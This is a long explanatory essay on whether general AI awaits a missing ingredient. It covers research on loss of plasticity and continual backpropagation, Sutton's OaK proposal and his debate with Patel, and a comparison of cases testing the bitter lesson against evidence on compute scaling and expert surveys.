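Suppose a tiny network predicts how many days a parcel will take. It adds a weight of 2 for every parcel and a weight of 1 if the parcel is going abroad, so it predicts 3 days for a foreign parcel. The parcel takes 5. Ordinary training might split the correction equally between the two weights, making them 3 and 2. The network now correctly predicts 5 days for the foreign parcel, but it also predicts 3 days for domestic parcels, for which its old prediction of 2 was correct. Training on a mixture of domestic and foreign parcels would prevent this, which is one reason developers train on large, shuffled datasets.

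A network can also lose plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers the old material. Sutton and five colleagues tested this systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*.

Dohare and colleagues turned the ImageNet photographs into a long series of tasks, in each of which a convolutional network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was tested on 200 others before moving on to a new pair. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning. In the 2023 version of the study, they report that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a linear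 network, one with no hidden layers.

Another experiment began with five classes of images and added five more at a time until there were 100. The network kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so its earlier training was helping. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

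The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have also applied to language models. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction of the floor, and the robot walked worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. When the robot changes how it walks, it also changes the data it collects, so its learning problem keeps shifting even when the floor stays the same.

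In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and backpropagation can't adjust the unit's incoming weights while its output is zero. Other units had become near-copies of one another.

Larger networks lost less plasticity in a test that took less computation and used handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a new way for each task, but even networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some. This comparison of network sizes is the most important in the study for the bitter lesson, but it covers only 150 tasks and can't show whether a model with a trillion weights would lose plasticity over the course of a job. Dohare and colleagues explain that a systematic study takes thousands of times more computation than training one network, which makes such a study of language models infeasible.

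### Continual backpropagation

A network starts with random weights, which give backpropagation a variety of units to improve. Dohare and colleagues found that this variety disappears during long training. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, restores it by replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones.

1. Give the network small random weights, as usual, and set every hidden unit's age and utility to zero.
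2. For each training example, make a prediction, measure the error and adjust the weights by backpropagation.
3. Add 1 to each unit's age and update its utility *u* to 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|, where *h* is the unit's output and the *w*s are the weights of its connections to the next layer.
4. In each layer, count the units older than a chosen threshold, multiply the count by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
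5. When the total passes 1, choose the least useful of these older units and subtract 1 from the total. Give the unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, age and utility to zero.

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.3. If its utility was 0.1, that contribution raises it only to 0.102, so a unit has to be unimportant over many examples before the algorithm replaces it. A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it can't disturb the network's existing behaviour. Its utility is also zero, so without the age threshold the algorithm would replace it again at once. In the 100-class experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 1 in 100,000, so the algorithm replaced one unit in that layer about every 200 steps.

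This small change eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment and gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs. With a mild penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps on the constant floor.

The study's abstract goes further, claiming that only methods that keep injecting diversity can maintain plasticity indefinitely. The results don't fully support this. L2 regularisation, a standard technique for decades, penalises large weights and adds nothing random, yet a network using it kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It worked less well for the robot, because its network's weights became too small for it to settle on good behaviour.

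Another remedy keeps backpropagation unchanged. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, stored past examples and processed them with a transformer, and the loss of plasticity disappeared in several kinds of task. They conjecture that the transformer adapts to each new task using the examples in its input.

Continual backpropagation also revives the neglected idea of generating new features and keeping the useful ones. Dohare and colleagues trace this idea to Oliver Selfridge's 1959 program Pandemonium and to many later methods.

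### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton's objection goes beyond frozen weights, as he explained in September 2025 in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. A language model learns from examples of what people did or wrote, so in Sutton's view it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. A system that learns from experience acts, observes the result, and changes if the result was unexpected. A language model can predict what a user will say next if asked, but its weights stay the same when the prediction is wrong.

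He also thinks language models lack goals. He uses McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal because the prediction doesn't influence the text. He argues that without a goal, no answer is better than another, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

Patel objected that the models that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model could have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics was a special case. The rules of mathematics determine what follows from each step, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions. This difference limits how much the Olympiad results prove. But his answer also implies that developers can give a language model a goal after its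 initial training, so his complaint about goals applies mainly to models that have only learned to predict text.

Sutton expects language models to run out of human text and lose to systems that get their data from experience. He told Patel that this would be "another instance of the bitter lesson". Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton repeated his essay's point that people who start from human knowledge tend to have trouble moving beyond it, though he admitted he was speculating about why.

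Later in the interview, he called the bitter lesson an observation about seventy years of history that need not apply to the next seventy. People who treat it as a law, including those who use it to predict that language models will fail, claim more than he does.

### OaK and Oak Lab

As an alternative, Sutton proposes an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until you reach it. Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options.

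The agent first constructs features that describe its situation and ranks them by usefulness. It sets itself the problem of bringing about each of the most useful features, then learns an option that does so and where that option leads. It can then plan in large steps, such as "go to the door", instead of individual movements. It also builds new features out of old ones, so its concepts can become more abstract over time. Designers supply this procedure but no knowledge of particular things such as doors. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of one of Sutton's talks, every part of the system learns continually.

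No large version of OaK exists. In a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026, Sutton said he couldn't show large-scale examples mainly because OaK depends on reliable continual learning and "we don't have it yet". The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the field has needed such learning for 40 years. OaK may have other gaps too. According to the blogger galtay's summary of a 2025 talk, Sutton sorted OaK's eight steps by progress, and one category was "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

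Sutton started Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes a two-part cure.

One part gives every weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves after an error, and the system learns these step sizes too. In the parcel example, the network would have learned from thousands of domestic deliveries to keep the general weight almost fixed. The foreign parcel would then change only the other weight, from 1 to 3. The network would predict 5 days for that parcel and still predict 2 days for domestic ones. The other part is continual backpropagation, which supplies new units for learning new material.

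So far there is little public evidence for the first part. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes Oak Lab's first research post, in which a method of this kind learned a real pattern from noisy data, while standard training also learned the noise. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he hopes to combine the two parts into a much better form of continual deep learning "in the next couple years".

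His timeline for human-level AI is not especially long either. In 2025 he told BetaKit, in *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, that the chance was one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. He had given the same odds about ten years earlier in his slides for *Creating Human-level AI*, along with a 10% chance that it would never happen. Keeping the same odds after a decade without success means he had become more optimistic about the years that remained.

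The slides also contain a projection that shows the risk of extending trends. Based on the steady improvement of Go programs, it had a computer becoming world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, after DeepMind added deep networks to tree search.

### Starting from imitation

Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the system sometimes produces one. A model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of writing a particular ten-token answer. A model that has learned to imitate people might get it right once in a hundred attempts, which is frequent enough for training to work.

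Patel also points out that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human games. AlphaZero was better, but people who wanted a program to beat the world's best players did not have to wait for it. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, which is in limited supply but was needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

This is a good answer to the claim that language models are a dead end, at least for someone forecasting the first general AI. Sutton may still be right about which method wins eventually. Patel thinks so himself, and expects that if language models reach general AI first, they will build successors based on Sutton's vision.

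### Learning without changing the weights

A language model can also learn from its context, the text it is currently processing. If you explain an invented card game to a model, it can play the game for the rest of the conversation. Patel says this already resembles human continual learning, and that it emerged from training on long sequences without anyone designing it. The ARC-AGI-3 results support him, since Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by keeping and reusing its earlier reasoning, without changing its weights.

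A model's context can hold only a limited number of tokens. An assistant that reads 100,000 tokens a day accumulates 25 million in a working year of 250 days. Comparing each token with every other would take 625 trillion comparisons in every attention step. Software can summarise old material, but that requires predicting which details will matter.

Javed accepts that some learning can happen in context but thinks a system must also be able to revise its most basic habits. He told Sequoia Capital about people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet. A model could write itself a note to watch its feet, but the note might not replace a skill that took years of practice.

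Patel agrees with Sutton that general AI needs to learn continually from its surroundings, and that current reinforcement learning doesn't do this. A reward for passing or failing carries at most one bit of information, while the attempt may take tens of thousands of tokens. A new employee learns from everything that happens during the work, including what a client likes and how the company works. Patel suggests letting a model decide when to train itself on something it has seen, just as it decides when to use a search engine. He calls himself agnostic about whether this would work, and researchers have told him that simply training on everything the model observes works badly.

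### Updating weights after release

Some companies already update their models' weights after release. Javed gives Sequoia Capital the example of Tab, Cursor's code-completion model. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. The size and variety of the batch protect the model from forgetting, as a mixture of parcels would have protected the small network.

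Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient. When a user wants to teach the model something specific, their data has to compete with everyone else's, and most tasks produce only a single stream of examples. Updating a large model after every example from one user would damage what it has already learned. He therefore calls the obstacle an "algorithmic gap", not just a matter of privacy or infrastructure.

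Cursor's method shows that a company can keep a deployed model improving at a skill that many customers share, but not that a model can learn one customer's business over several months, which is closer to what Sutton and Patel think general AI requires.

### Knowledge and general methods

Continual learning is a general method rather than knowledge of a domain, so Sutton can say it is missing without contradicting his essay. One test of the difference is whether designers would have to rewrite the ingredient for a different world. A rule about rooks is useless outside chess. Continual backpropagation needed different settings for photographs and for a walking robot, but it contains no facts about either. Sutton had drawn a similar distinction in his slides between "design" from people's intuitions about intelligence and "meta-design" of only general principles and algorithms.

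The failures of hand-written chess knowledge and of Cyc are therefore poor evidence against continual learning as an ingredient. But being general doesn't make continual learning necessary. Hidden Markov models and LSTMs were general methods too, and other general methods replaced them. To justify as much confidence in continual learning as in search or self-play, Sutton would need to show large systems that keep improving with more compute and experience, and he has said he can't do that yet.

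Sutton claims that experience scales better than human text. However, faster chips don't make a customer reply sooner or a laboratory solve a protein structure faster. Simulators would remove this limit, but Sutton and Javed object that any simulator people build is tiny compared with the world and needs people to correct it. They want agents to learn their own simulators from experience, which still comes at the world's pace. If many copies of an agent shared what they learn, as Sutton expects, the supply of experience would grow with the number of copies in use. Companies whose language models have millions of users would then have an advantage in collecting it.

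### Inventing it or adding it

How long continual learning could delay general AI depends on how much of it people still have to invent. Javed doubts that anyone could apply Oak Lab's algorithms to an existing language model, because the system has to learn its step sizes together with its weights. If he is right, developers would have to train a new model from scratch. That is expensive, but they already do it regularly, so it wouldn't add decades if the algorithms work at scale.

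Javed makes a stronger argument for delay when he says that a new approach will probably perform worse before it performs better. Large laboratories may be unwilling to accept the initial drop in performance because they have products to sell. A small company can accept it but can't afford the largest training runs.

The best reason to expect a long wait is that researchers have worked on forgetting for more than thirty years without finding a general solution, so an estimate of a couple of years may be far too optimistic. But for most of that time, retraining from scratch was an acceptable substitute, and companies had little reason to spend heavily on anything better. They have more reason now that they want AI agents to work on long projects.

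The evidence suggests that loss of plasticity can be addressed by adding to existing methods. Penalising large weights, storing examples and replacing idle units all work with ordinary neural networks, at least at small scale. It is less clear whether such additions are enough for learning from a single stream without forgetting, and the more ambitious parts of OaK, in which an agent invents its own abstractions, may well need new ideas.

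Developers could test how much continual learning matters by giving two copies of a model the same job for several months. Both would keep notes, but only one would also update its weights. If that copy became clearly better at the job and kept its other skills, Sutton's missing ingredient would matter a great deal. If the two did equally well, notes and occasional retraining would be an adequate substitute, and developers would not have to wait for continual learning to build general AI.

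## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases involve ten ingredients, because three of the cases cover two each: chess and Go, speech and common sense, and vision and language. The table below gives the time from an early claim or proposal to the year when programs reached the ability. For Go, that time starts in 1997, when the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might take a hundred years or more to beat people. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) mentions this forecast, which proved wrong after 19 years.

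| Case | Ingredient | Kind | What happened to it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | An expert's understanding of the game | Domain knowledge | Partly built in, later learned from self-play | Over 20 years, to 1997 |
| Go | Principles of good play | Domain knowledge | Learned from games | 19 years, to 2016 |
| Speech | A native speaker's understanding | Domain knowledge | Bypassed | About 30 years, to the late 1990s |
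| Common sense | Hand-written everyday knowledge | Domain knowledge | Learned from text | 35 years, to 2019 |
| Vision | Convolution | In between | Kept, now optional | 32 years, to 2012 |
| Language | The transformer | General mechanism | Kept | New in 2017 |
| Proteins | Geometry and evolutionary comparisons | Domain knowledge | Kept in part | Still in use after five years |
| ARC puzzles | Core Knowledge and symbolic program search | Both | Bypassed | 5 years, to 2024 |
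| Proof | A symbolic engine inside the reasoner | General mechanism | Bypassed, though an external checker remains useful | 24 years, to 2025 |
| Lasting improvement in use | Continual learning | General mechanism | Undecided | Over 30 years so far |

In four of the five cases involving domain knowledge, a general method eventually learned the knowledge or worked without it. Protein structure is the exception, and chess is only a partial example, since Deep Blue won with thousands of hand-made features. The evidence on general mechanisms, which include most of the ingredients that people now call neglected, is much more limited and more mixed.

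The waits were also long, and people who expected a delay of decades were often right about its length, even when they were wrong about what would end it. However, compute had to grow much more after the early claims than after the 2019 claim about the ARC puzzles.

### The return on extra compute

Whether an ingredient lasts may depend less on its kind than on how it affects the gains from extra compute. On this hypothesis, built-in structure lasts if it increases those gains and is displaced if it caps them.

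Suppose a chess programmer adds two rules. One rejects illegal moves, so the program spends time only on moves it could play. The other forbids giving up the queen for a lesser piece. On a slow machine the queen rule probably wins games, because most queen sacrifices are mistakes. A faster machine could tell the good sacrifices from the bad ones, but the rule stops it from considering any of them, so more compute won't recover the wins it misses. A reader commenting on Brooks's post describes the aim as knowledge that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions", and adds that how to achieve this is not at all obvious.

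Faster computers did little to help Cyc's staff write assertions, whereas self-play, reasoning at answer time and proof checkers all make extra compute more useful. The transformer does so especially clearly. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, and they estimated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. But a better rule for adjusting the weights seemed to give the same gain at every scale. An improvement of that kind saves a fixed number of years and neither raises nor caps the return on extra compute.

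Knowledge of physics can also remain useful. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites measurements by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. The networks' design affected how fast they improved with scale, and those that respected physical symmetries kept their advantage as they grew.

Convolution fits the hypothesis badly. Someone who applied the hypothesis in 2020, when vision transformers overtook convolutional networks, would have dismissed convolution, but it caught up by 2023. The protein alignments also fit badly, because they supply extra data and a rule about compute offers little guidance in a field that is short of data.

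*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* offers Stockfish as a counterexample. Its rival Leela started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Stockfish's developers added a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's to their hand-tuned search, and Stockfish overtook Leela. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the search rules make extra compute more useful, because they let Stockfish look further ahead with each faster machine. That is probably true, but the reply also shows how easily people can make the hypothesis fit a result they already know.

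To apply the rule beforehand, researchers need to measure how performance changes with compute. While planning the hardware, Deep Blue's team estimated that a machine ten times as fast would gain 200 Elo points, and Thompson and colleagues later calculated 242 points from six decades of chess programs. Nobody could have made a useful estimate like this for Go in 1997, because Monte Carlo tree search arrived only in 2006.

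Researchers can therefore use the hypothesis to help choose between designs that already run at several sizes, but not to settle whether AI needs an ingredient that nobody has built yet, such as a complete version of Sutton's OaK.

### Hindsight in the record

Sutton chose his examples after he knew the results. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that success is also easy to measure in all four fields. A game has a winner, and people can compare a transcript with the recording and label most objects in a photograph. Most organisations, by contrast, find it hard to define their goals. Sutton's examples therefore cover the kind of problem where search and learning have the clearest signal.

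General methods that failed, such as NeuroChess, rarely appear in such histories. Suppose researchers try ten general methods in some field, nine fail, and the tenth beats the hand-built programs. A general method won, but someone picking one of the ten at random would have had only a 10% chance of choosing it. Likewise, the bitter lesson could be right about general methods even if language models are not the ones that succeed, and Sutton himself thinks they won't be.

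The word "general" is also flexible. Sutton warns against building in symmetries, yet he counts convolutional networks, which have one built in, as a success for general methods. Now that vision transformers have succeeded, people can call convolution human knowledge that computation made unnecessary, but they could have called it a general method if vision transformers had failed. It is fairer to choose a test in advance, such as whether designers would have to rewrite the structure for a different domain. Convolution does fairly well on this test because it works on both photographs and Go boards. AlphaFold's triangle updates do worse because they assume that the problem involves relations between three points.

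The cases are also not independent. Deep networks running on similar chips produced the recent successes in vision, Go, speech, language and protein structure. These successes are closer to one very successful method spreading across several fields than to separate trials of general methods.

### Brooks's reply

Brooks's main example of the human design hidden in successful systems is convolution. In *A Better Lesson* he predicted that making a network learn what convolution builds in would increase the computation needed for training by "many orders of magnitude". He also argued that someone had to design a specific network for most machine-learning problems, and that putting knowledge into labels and training sets was as much "building knowledge in" as writing it into the program. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) interprets him as saying that it is false to call these successes pure search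 and learning, because people's design choices made them work.

Vision transformers proved his prediction about convolution wrong, at least for large data sets. His remark about designing a network for each problem is also out of date, because developers now use variants of the transformer for text, photographs and proteins.

Brooks is right that designing the transformer took a lot of human ingenuity. But people only had to design it once, whereas Cyc's staff had to write new assertions for every subject. Human effort that carries over between domains doesn't delay general AI in the way Lenat's project suggested. Brooks's objection is still strong where the effort doesn't carry over, as when developers have to write new problems and checks for each skill.

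He also makes his own missing-ingredient claim. He writes that people can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions, "so something is missing". In one of his examples, a self-driving car's network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they can judge an object's colour under different lighting.

Brooks concludes that engineers should count everything a system uses, including human work, money and power. A self-driving car's computers, for example, used about 2,500 watts in 2019, while a brain uses 20. This standard is sensible for choosing what to build but less useful for predicting when the first general AI will appear, because the first system of its kind can be very inefficient, as Deep Blue was.

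### How much of progress compute explains

Thompson and colleagues avoid some of the problems of picking examples by comparing many systems within each field. They collected performance and compute figures for five fields, covering up to six decades, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. They calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

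| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73% to 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

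The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues searched about 200 papers on protein structure and found usable compute figures for only five systems. For oil, they had reliable data from one company, and before analyzing it they removed the trend caused by drilling the easiest wells first.

These percentages don't show how much of the improvement compute caused, because compute and human knowledge both grew over the decades, and a line fitted to compute alone also picks up the effect of anything that grew with it. Thompson and colleagues argue that compute does cause improvement, since engineers test this before they buy larger machines. The American weather agency, for instance, can take a forecast that normally runs on its computers for one hour, let it run for two, and see whether it gets better. But Thompson and colleagues also say that the share they attribute to compute includes the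 changes in algorithms needed to use it.

In chess, the line leaves only 12% of the variation for everything other than compute, including algorithmic improvements that didn't depend on it. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more compute. By that estimate, better ideas could have replaced nearly all of Deep Blue's hardware if anyone had had them at the time.

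The weather results support the hypothesis about returns better than they support the simpler view that methods built on human knowledge do worse. The forecasting models in the study solve physics equations for each block of the atmosphere, and this built-in knowledge makes a faster computer useful. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

### AI agents that design algorithms

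In 2026 three groups tested how much human-designed structure helps an AI agent. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the result.

*SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models write heuristics, or rules of thumb, for problems such as finding a short route through many cities. Earlier frameworks give the model narrow jobs, such as combining two old heuristics, and use hand-written software to manage the process. In SimpleEvol, the model works through a single sequence of attempts, in which it proposes a heuristic, gets feedback on how well it performed, and periodically summarises the lessons so far.

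The researchers scored how hand-crafted each framework was by adding the number of components that steer the search, the number of different jobs given to the model, and the logarithm of the number of calls to it. They then ran each framework with ten language models and measured how steeply results improved as the models got better.

| Framework | Hand-craftedness | Slope, city routes | Slope, delivery routes |
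|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

The simpler the framework, the more it gained from a better model, as the hypothesis predicts if the model's ability takes the place of compute. But the table has only four frameworks, and the team invented both the index and the framework that did best on it. The performance score also favours frameworks that do well with strong models, because it is 1 divided by the average gap from a reference solution. Cutting the gap from 5% to 4% therefore adds half as much to the score as cutting it from 10% to 5%.

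The remaining structure in SimpleEvol mattered. When the team stopped showing a small model the best heuristic so far, its gap rose from 10.0% to 14.6% on 50-city routes and from 3.1% to 11.5% on delivery routes.

Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue in *The FIL Hypothesis* that the bitter lesson depends on fast feedback. FIL stands for "feedback information loop", the time it takes to find out whether an answer is right. If each check takes an hour, a million checks in a row take 114 years. Suppose an agent designs chemicals, each test takes a day, and one design in a hundred works. In 30 days, a single laboratory has a 26% chance of finding one that works. Ten laboratories would raise this to 95% but may be too expensive. If expert knowledge raised the success rate to one in twenty, a single laboratory would have a 79% chance.

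One study tested expert guidance on 100 tasks that required writing fast programs for graphics processors, where checking a program takes minutes. The ordinary agent revised its code after each result. The guided agent also got advice for the stage at which its code was failing, so it first made the program compile, then run, then give correct answers, and then run faster. Guidance increased the share of correct programs for all six models, from 21% to 33% for the best one, but had little effect on speed.

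Rozanov and colleagues then tried models with extra training on code. Expert guidance raised one general model from 2% to 12% correct. A version of that model trained on more code scored 22% without guidance and 23% with it. More data helped more than guidance did, and after the extra training the guidance added almost nothing, much as Sutton would expect. The researchers see this as evidence that built-in knowledge helps when data are scarce. But they did not vary how long feedback took, so their main hypothesis about slow feedback remains plausible but untested.

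In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to design methods for six machine-learning tasks, including recognising bird species and forecasting the weather. Each agent tried each task with and without a collection of human papers and code, and had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor. Results were better with the collection in 20 of the 36 comparisons, worse in 15 and the same in one. If the collection made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

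This doesn't show that human knowledge was useless, because the agents opened only 5.4% of the papers and code they received and had already learned a lot about existing methods during training. About 45% of their designs matched a human one in every main component, and another 28% differed in just one. Only 3.2% fell outside the range of designs the researchers had mapped from human work.

Ten of the 72 runs matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on one task, classifying emotions in text. In all ten, the best method combined the predictions of several models, a standard technique. The agents in these experiments mostly recombined familiar methods and seldom searched the literature for others, so they would be unlikely to revive a neglected ingredient unless somebody pointed them to it. They might explore more widely with a larger budget.

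## What this means for forecasts that wait for a missing ingredient

Anyone who expects general AI to be decades away because an ingredient is missing is making up to four separate claims.

1. Current methods cannot reach general AI without some further ingredient.
2. Nobody yet knows that ingredient in a form that developers could use.
3. Finding it will take a long time.
4. Turning it into a working general AI will also take a long time.

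The forecast doesn't need all four claims to be true. When an idea has already been published, as convolution had been by 1990, only the work of applying it can cause a delay. But the forecast always requires that current methods fall short, and most people who make it also assume that the search for a fix will be slow. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that current methods fall short, 80% sure that, if they do, nobody knows how to fix them, and 60% sure that the search would then take more than twenty years. The chance that all three are true is 38%.

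The bitter lesson is strongest as evidence against the claim that AI needs domain knowledge, because general methods learned that knowledge or did without it in four of the five cases that involved it. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI needs a new general mechanism, since the transformer and reasoning at answer time both made a large difference. It provides almost no evidence about whether somebody already knows the missing ingredient. There is some reason to expect a shorter search, because cheaper compute lets researchers test more ideas. There is better reason to expect that companies could start using a new general method quickly, because they could run it on machines they already own.

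### The case that language models are not enough

Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading network of 1989, said before he left Meta in 2025 that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, a world model, which learns how things behave so that an agent can predict the results of its actions. A network that predicts a video pixel by pixel has to handle a lot of irrelevant detail. LeCun's design, JEPA, compresses the scene into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change. If a hand pushes a cup off a table, the model should predict that the cup will fall but can ignore the reflections on its handle.

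A robot using Meta's version of this design followed commands to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants agents to plan with such models, but so far this works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

LeCun's best evidence is how little experience people need to learn a skill. A teenager in Florida has to log 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation.

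Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in late 2025 that evolution might explain part of this gap, because our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But he added that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from far less data than a language model does. He concludes that people have a better general way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge. If he is right, the missing ingredient is the kind of general method that Sutton's essay favours.

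Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person, Sutskever said 5 to 20 years.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, made a similar prediction in early 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to improve language models mainly where answers are easy to check, and thought no known approach would lead to general AI. He also argued that technology often advances in jumps. The aeroplane, for example, didn't come from gradual improvements to carriages. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute his prediction, because answers are easiest to check in mathematics. But he thought few major insights were still missing, and his rough guess was that general AI would take 5 to 15 years.

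In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus takes a remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as support for his view. Altman had said he would bet that somebody will find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, a gain of that size would be equivalent to using about 350 times as much compute. But someone can expect a large improvement without thinking that general AI depends on it, and Altman suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus gives no date for general AI in the essay.

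The broadest evidence of expert doubt is a survey of 475 people that AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, ran for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to the researcher Teun van der Weij, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve general AI. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The Decoder lists weaknesses described in the report, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events.

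The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers expected to need something new, but that question didn't cover how long it would take to find. They answered by early 2025, before language models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or solved most of ARC-AGI-2, so some may have changed their minds since.

### One missing idea or several

Sutskever and Ruthenis expect a new idea but not a wait of many decades. A longer forecast needs a further argument, and the most plausible one is that several ideas are missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes this argument in five steps in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Abram Demski, a fellow AI safety researcher who put the chance of general AI by 2030 at about 60%.

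1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't contain these ideas until somebody puts them there, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. Forecasters should therefore be fairly uncertain about when general AI will arrive.
5. That uncertainty spreads the probability over a long period.

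He put the chance that the leading laboratories' work would produce general AI by 2030 at less than 4%. He also thinks that when a language model does something impressive, people conclude only that the model is more intelligent than they thought, when they should also conclude that the task required less intelligence than they thought. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a good example.

Demski replied that laboratories had already changed their methods twice when they needed to. In 2022 they began training models on human judgements of their answers, and in 2024 they introduced reasoning models. An attendee at a live version of the debate compared this to whack-a-mole, because new shortcomings keep appearing. Demski accepted the comparison but pointed out that developers can try as often as they like. Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing ideas are much harder to find than these changes were, and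 that most scientists never have even one idea of that kind.

One of the weaknesses that Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed on has since become less serious. Demski wrote in 2025 that language models usually made a basic logical error when he asked them to prove a new theorem. A year later, models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Benson-Tilsen can reply that finding a proof is different from inventing the concepts that a field needs, and the 2026 results leave open whether models can invent such concepts.

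Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives some support to forecasts that wait for a missing ingredient. He recalls that he would once have expected a system that understood things generally, learned from a few examples and reasoned to be enough for general AI. Models can now do all three to a considerable degree, but they can't do most office jobs without help. He expects the same to happen again by 2030, with good progress on continual learning but further obstacles that nobody has yet named.

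A second pattern in the history of AI counts against short forecasts. People have often wrongly believed that a machine needed some ingredient to do a task, but they have also wrongly believed that a machine able to do the task would be generally intelligent. Someone who cites the first mistake to dismiss a missing ingredient should also consider the second when estimating how many ingredients remain.

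Another forecaster goes much further. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, gives general AI less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, which first imitated human games and then trained for 60,000 years of game time. A professional who played for two thirds of every day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. The essay adds that many skills leave few records to learn from. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy are public, for example.

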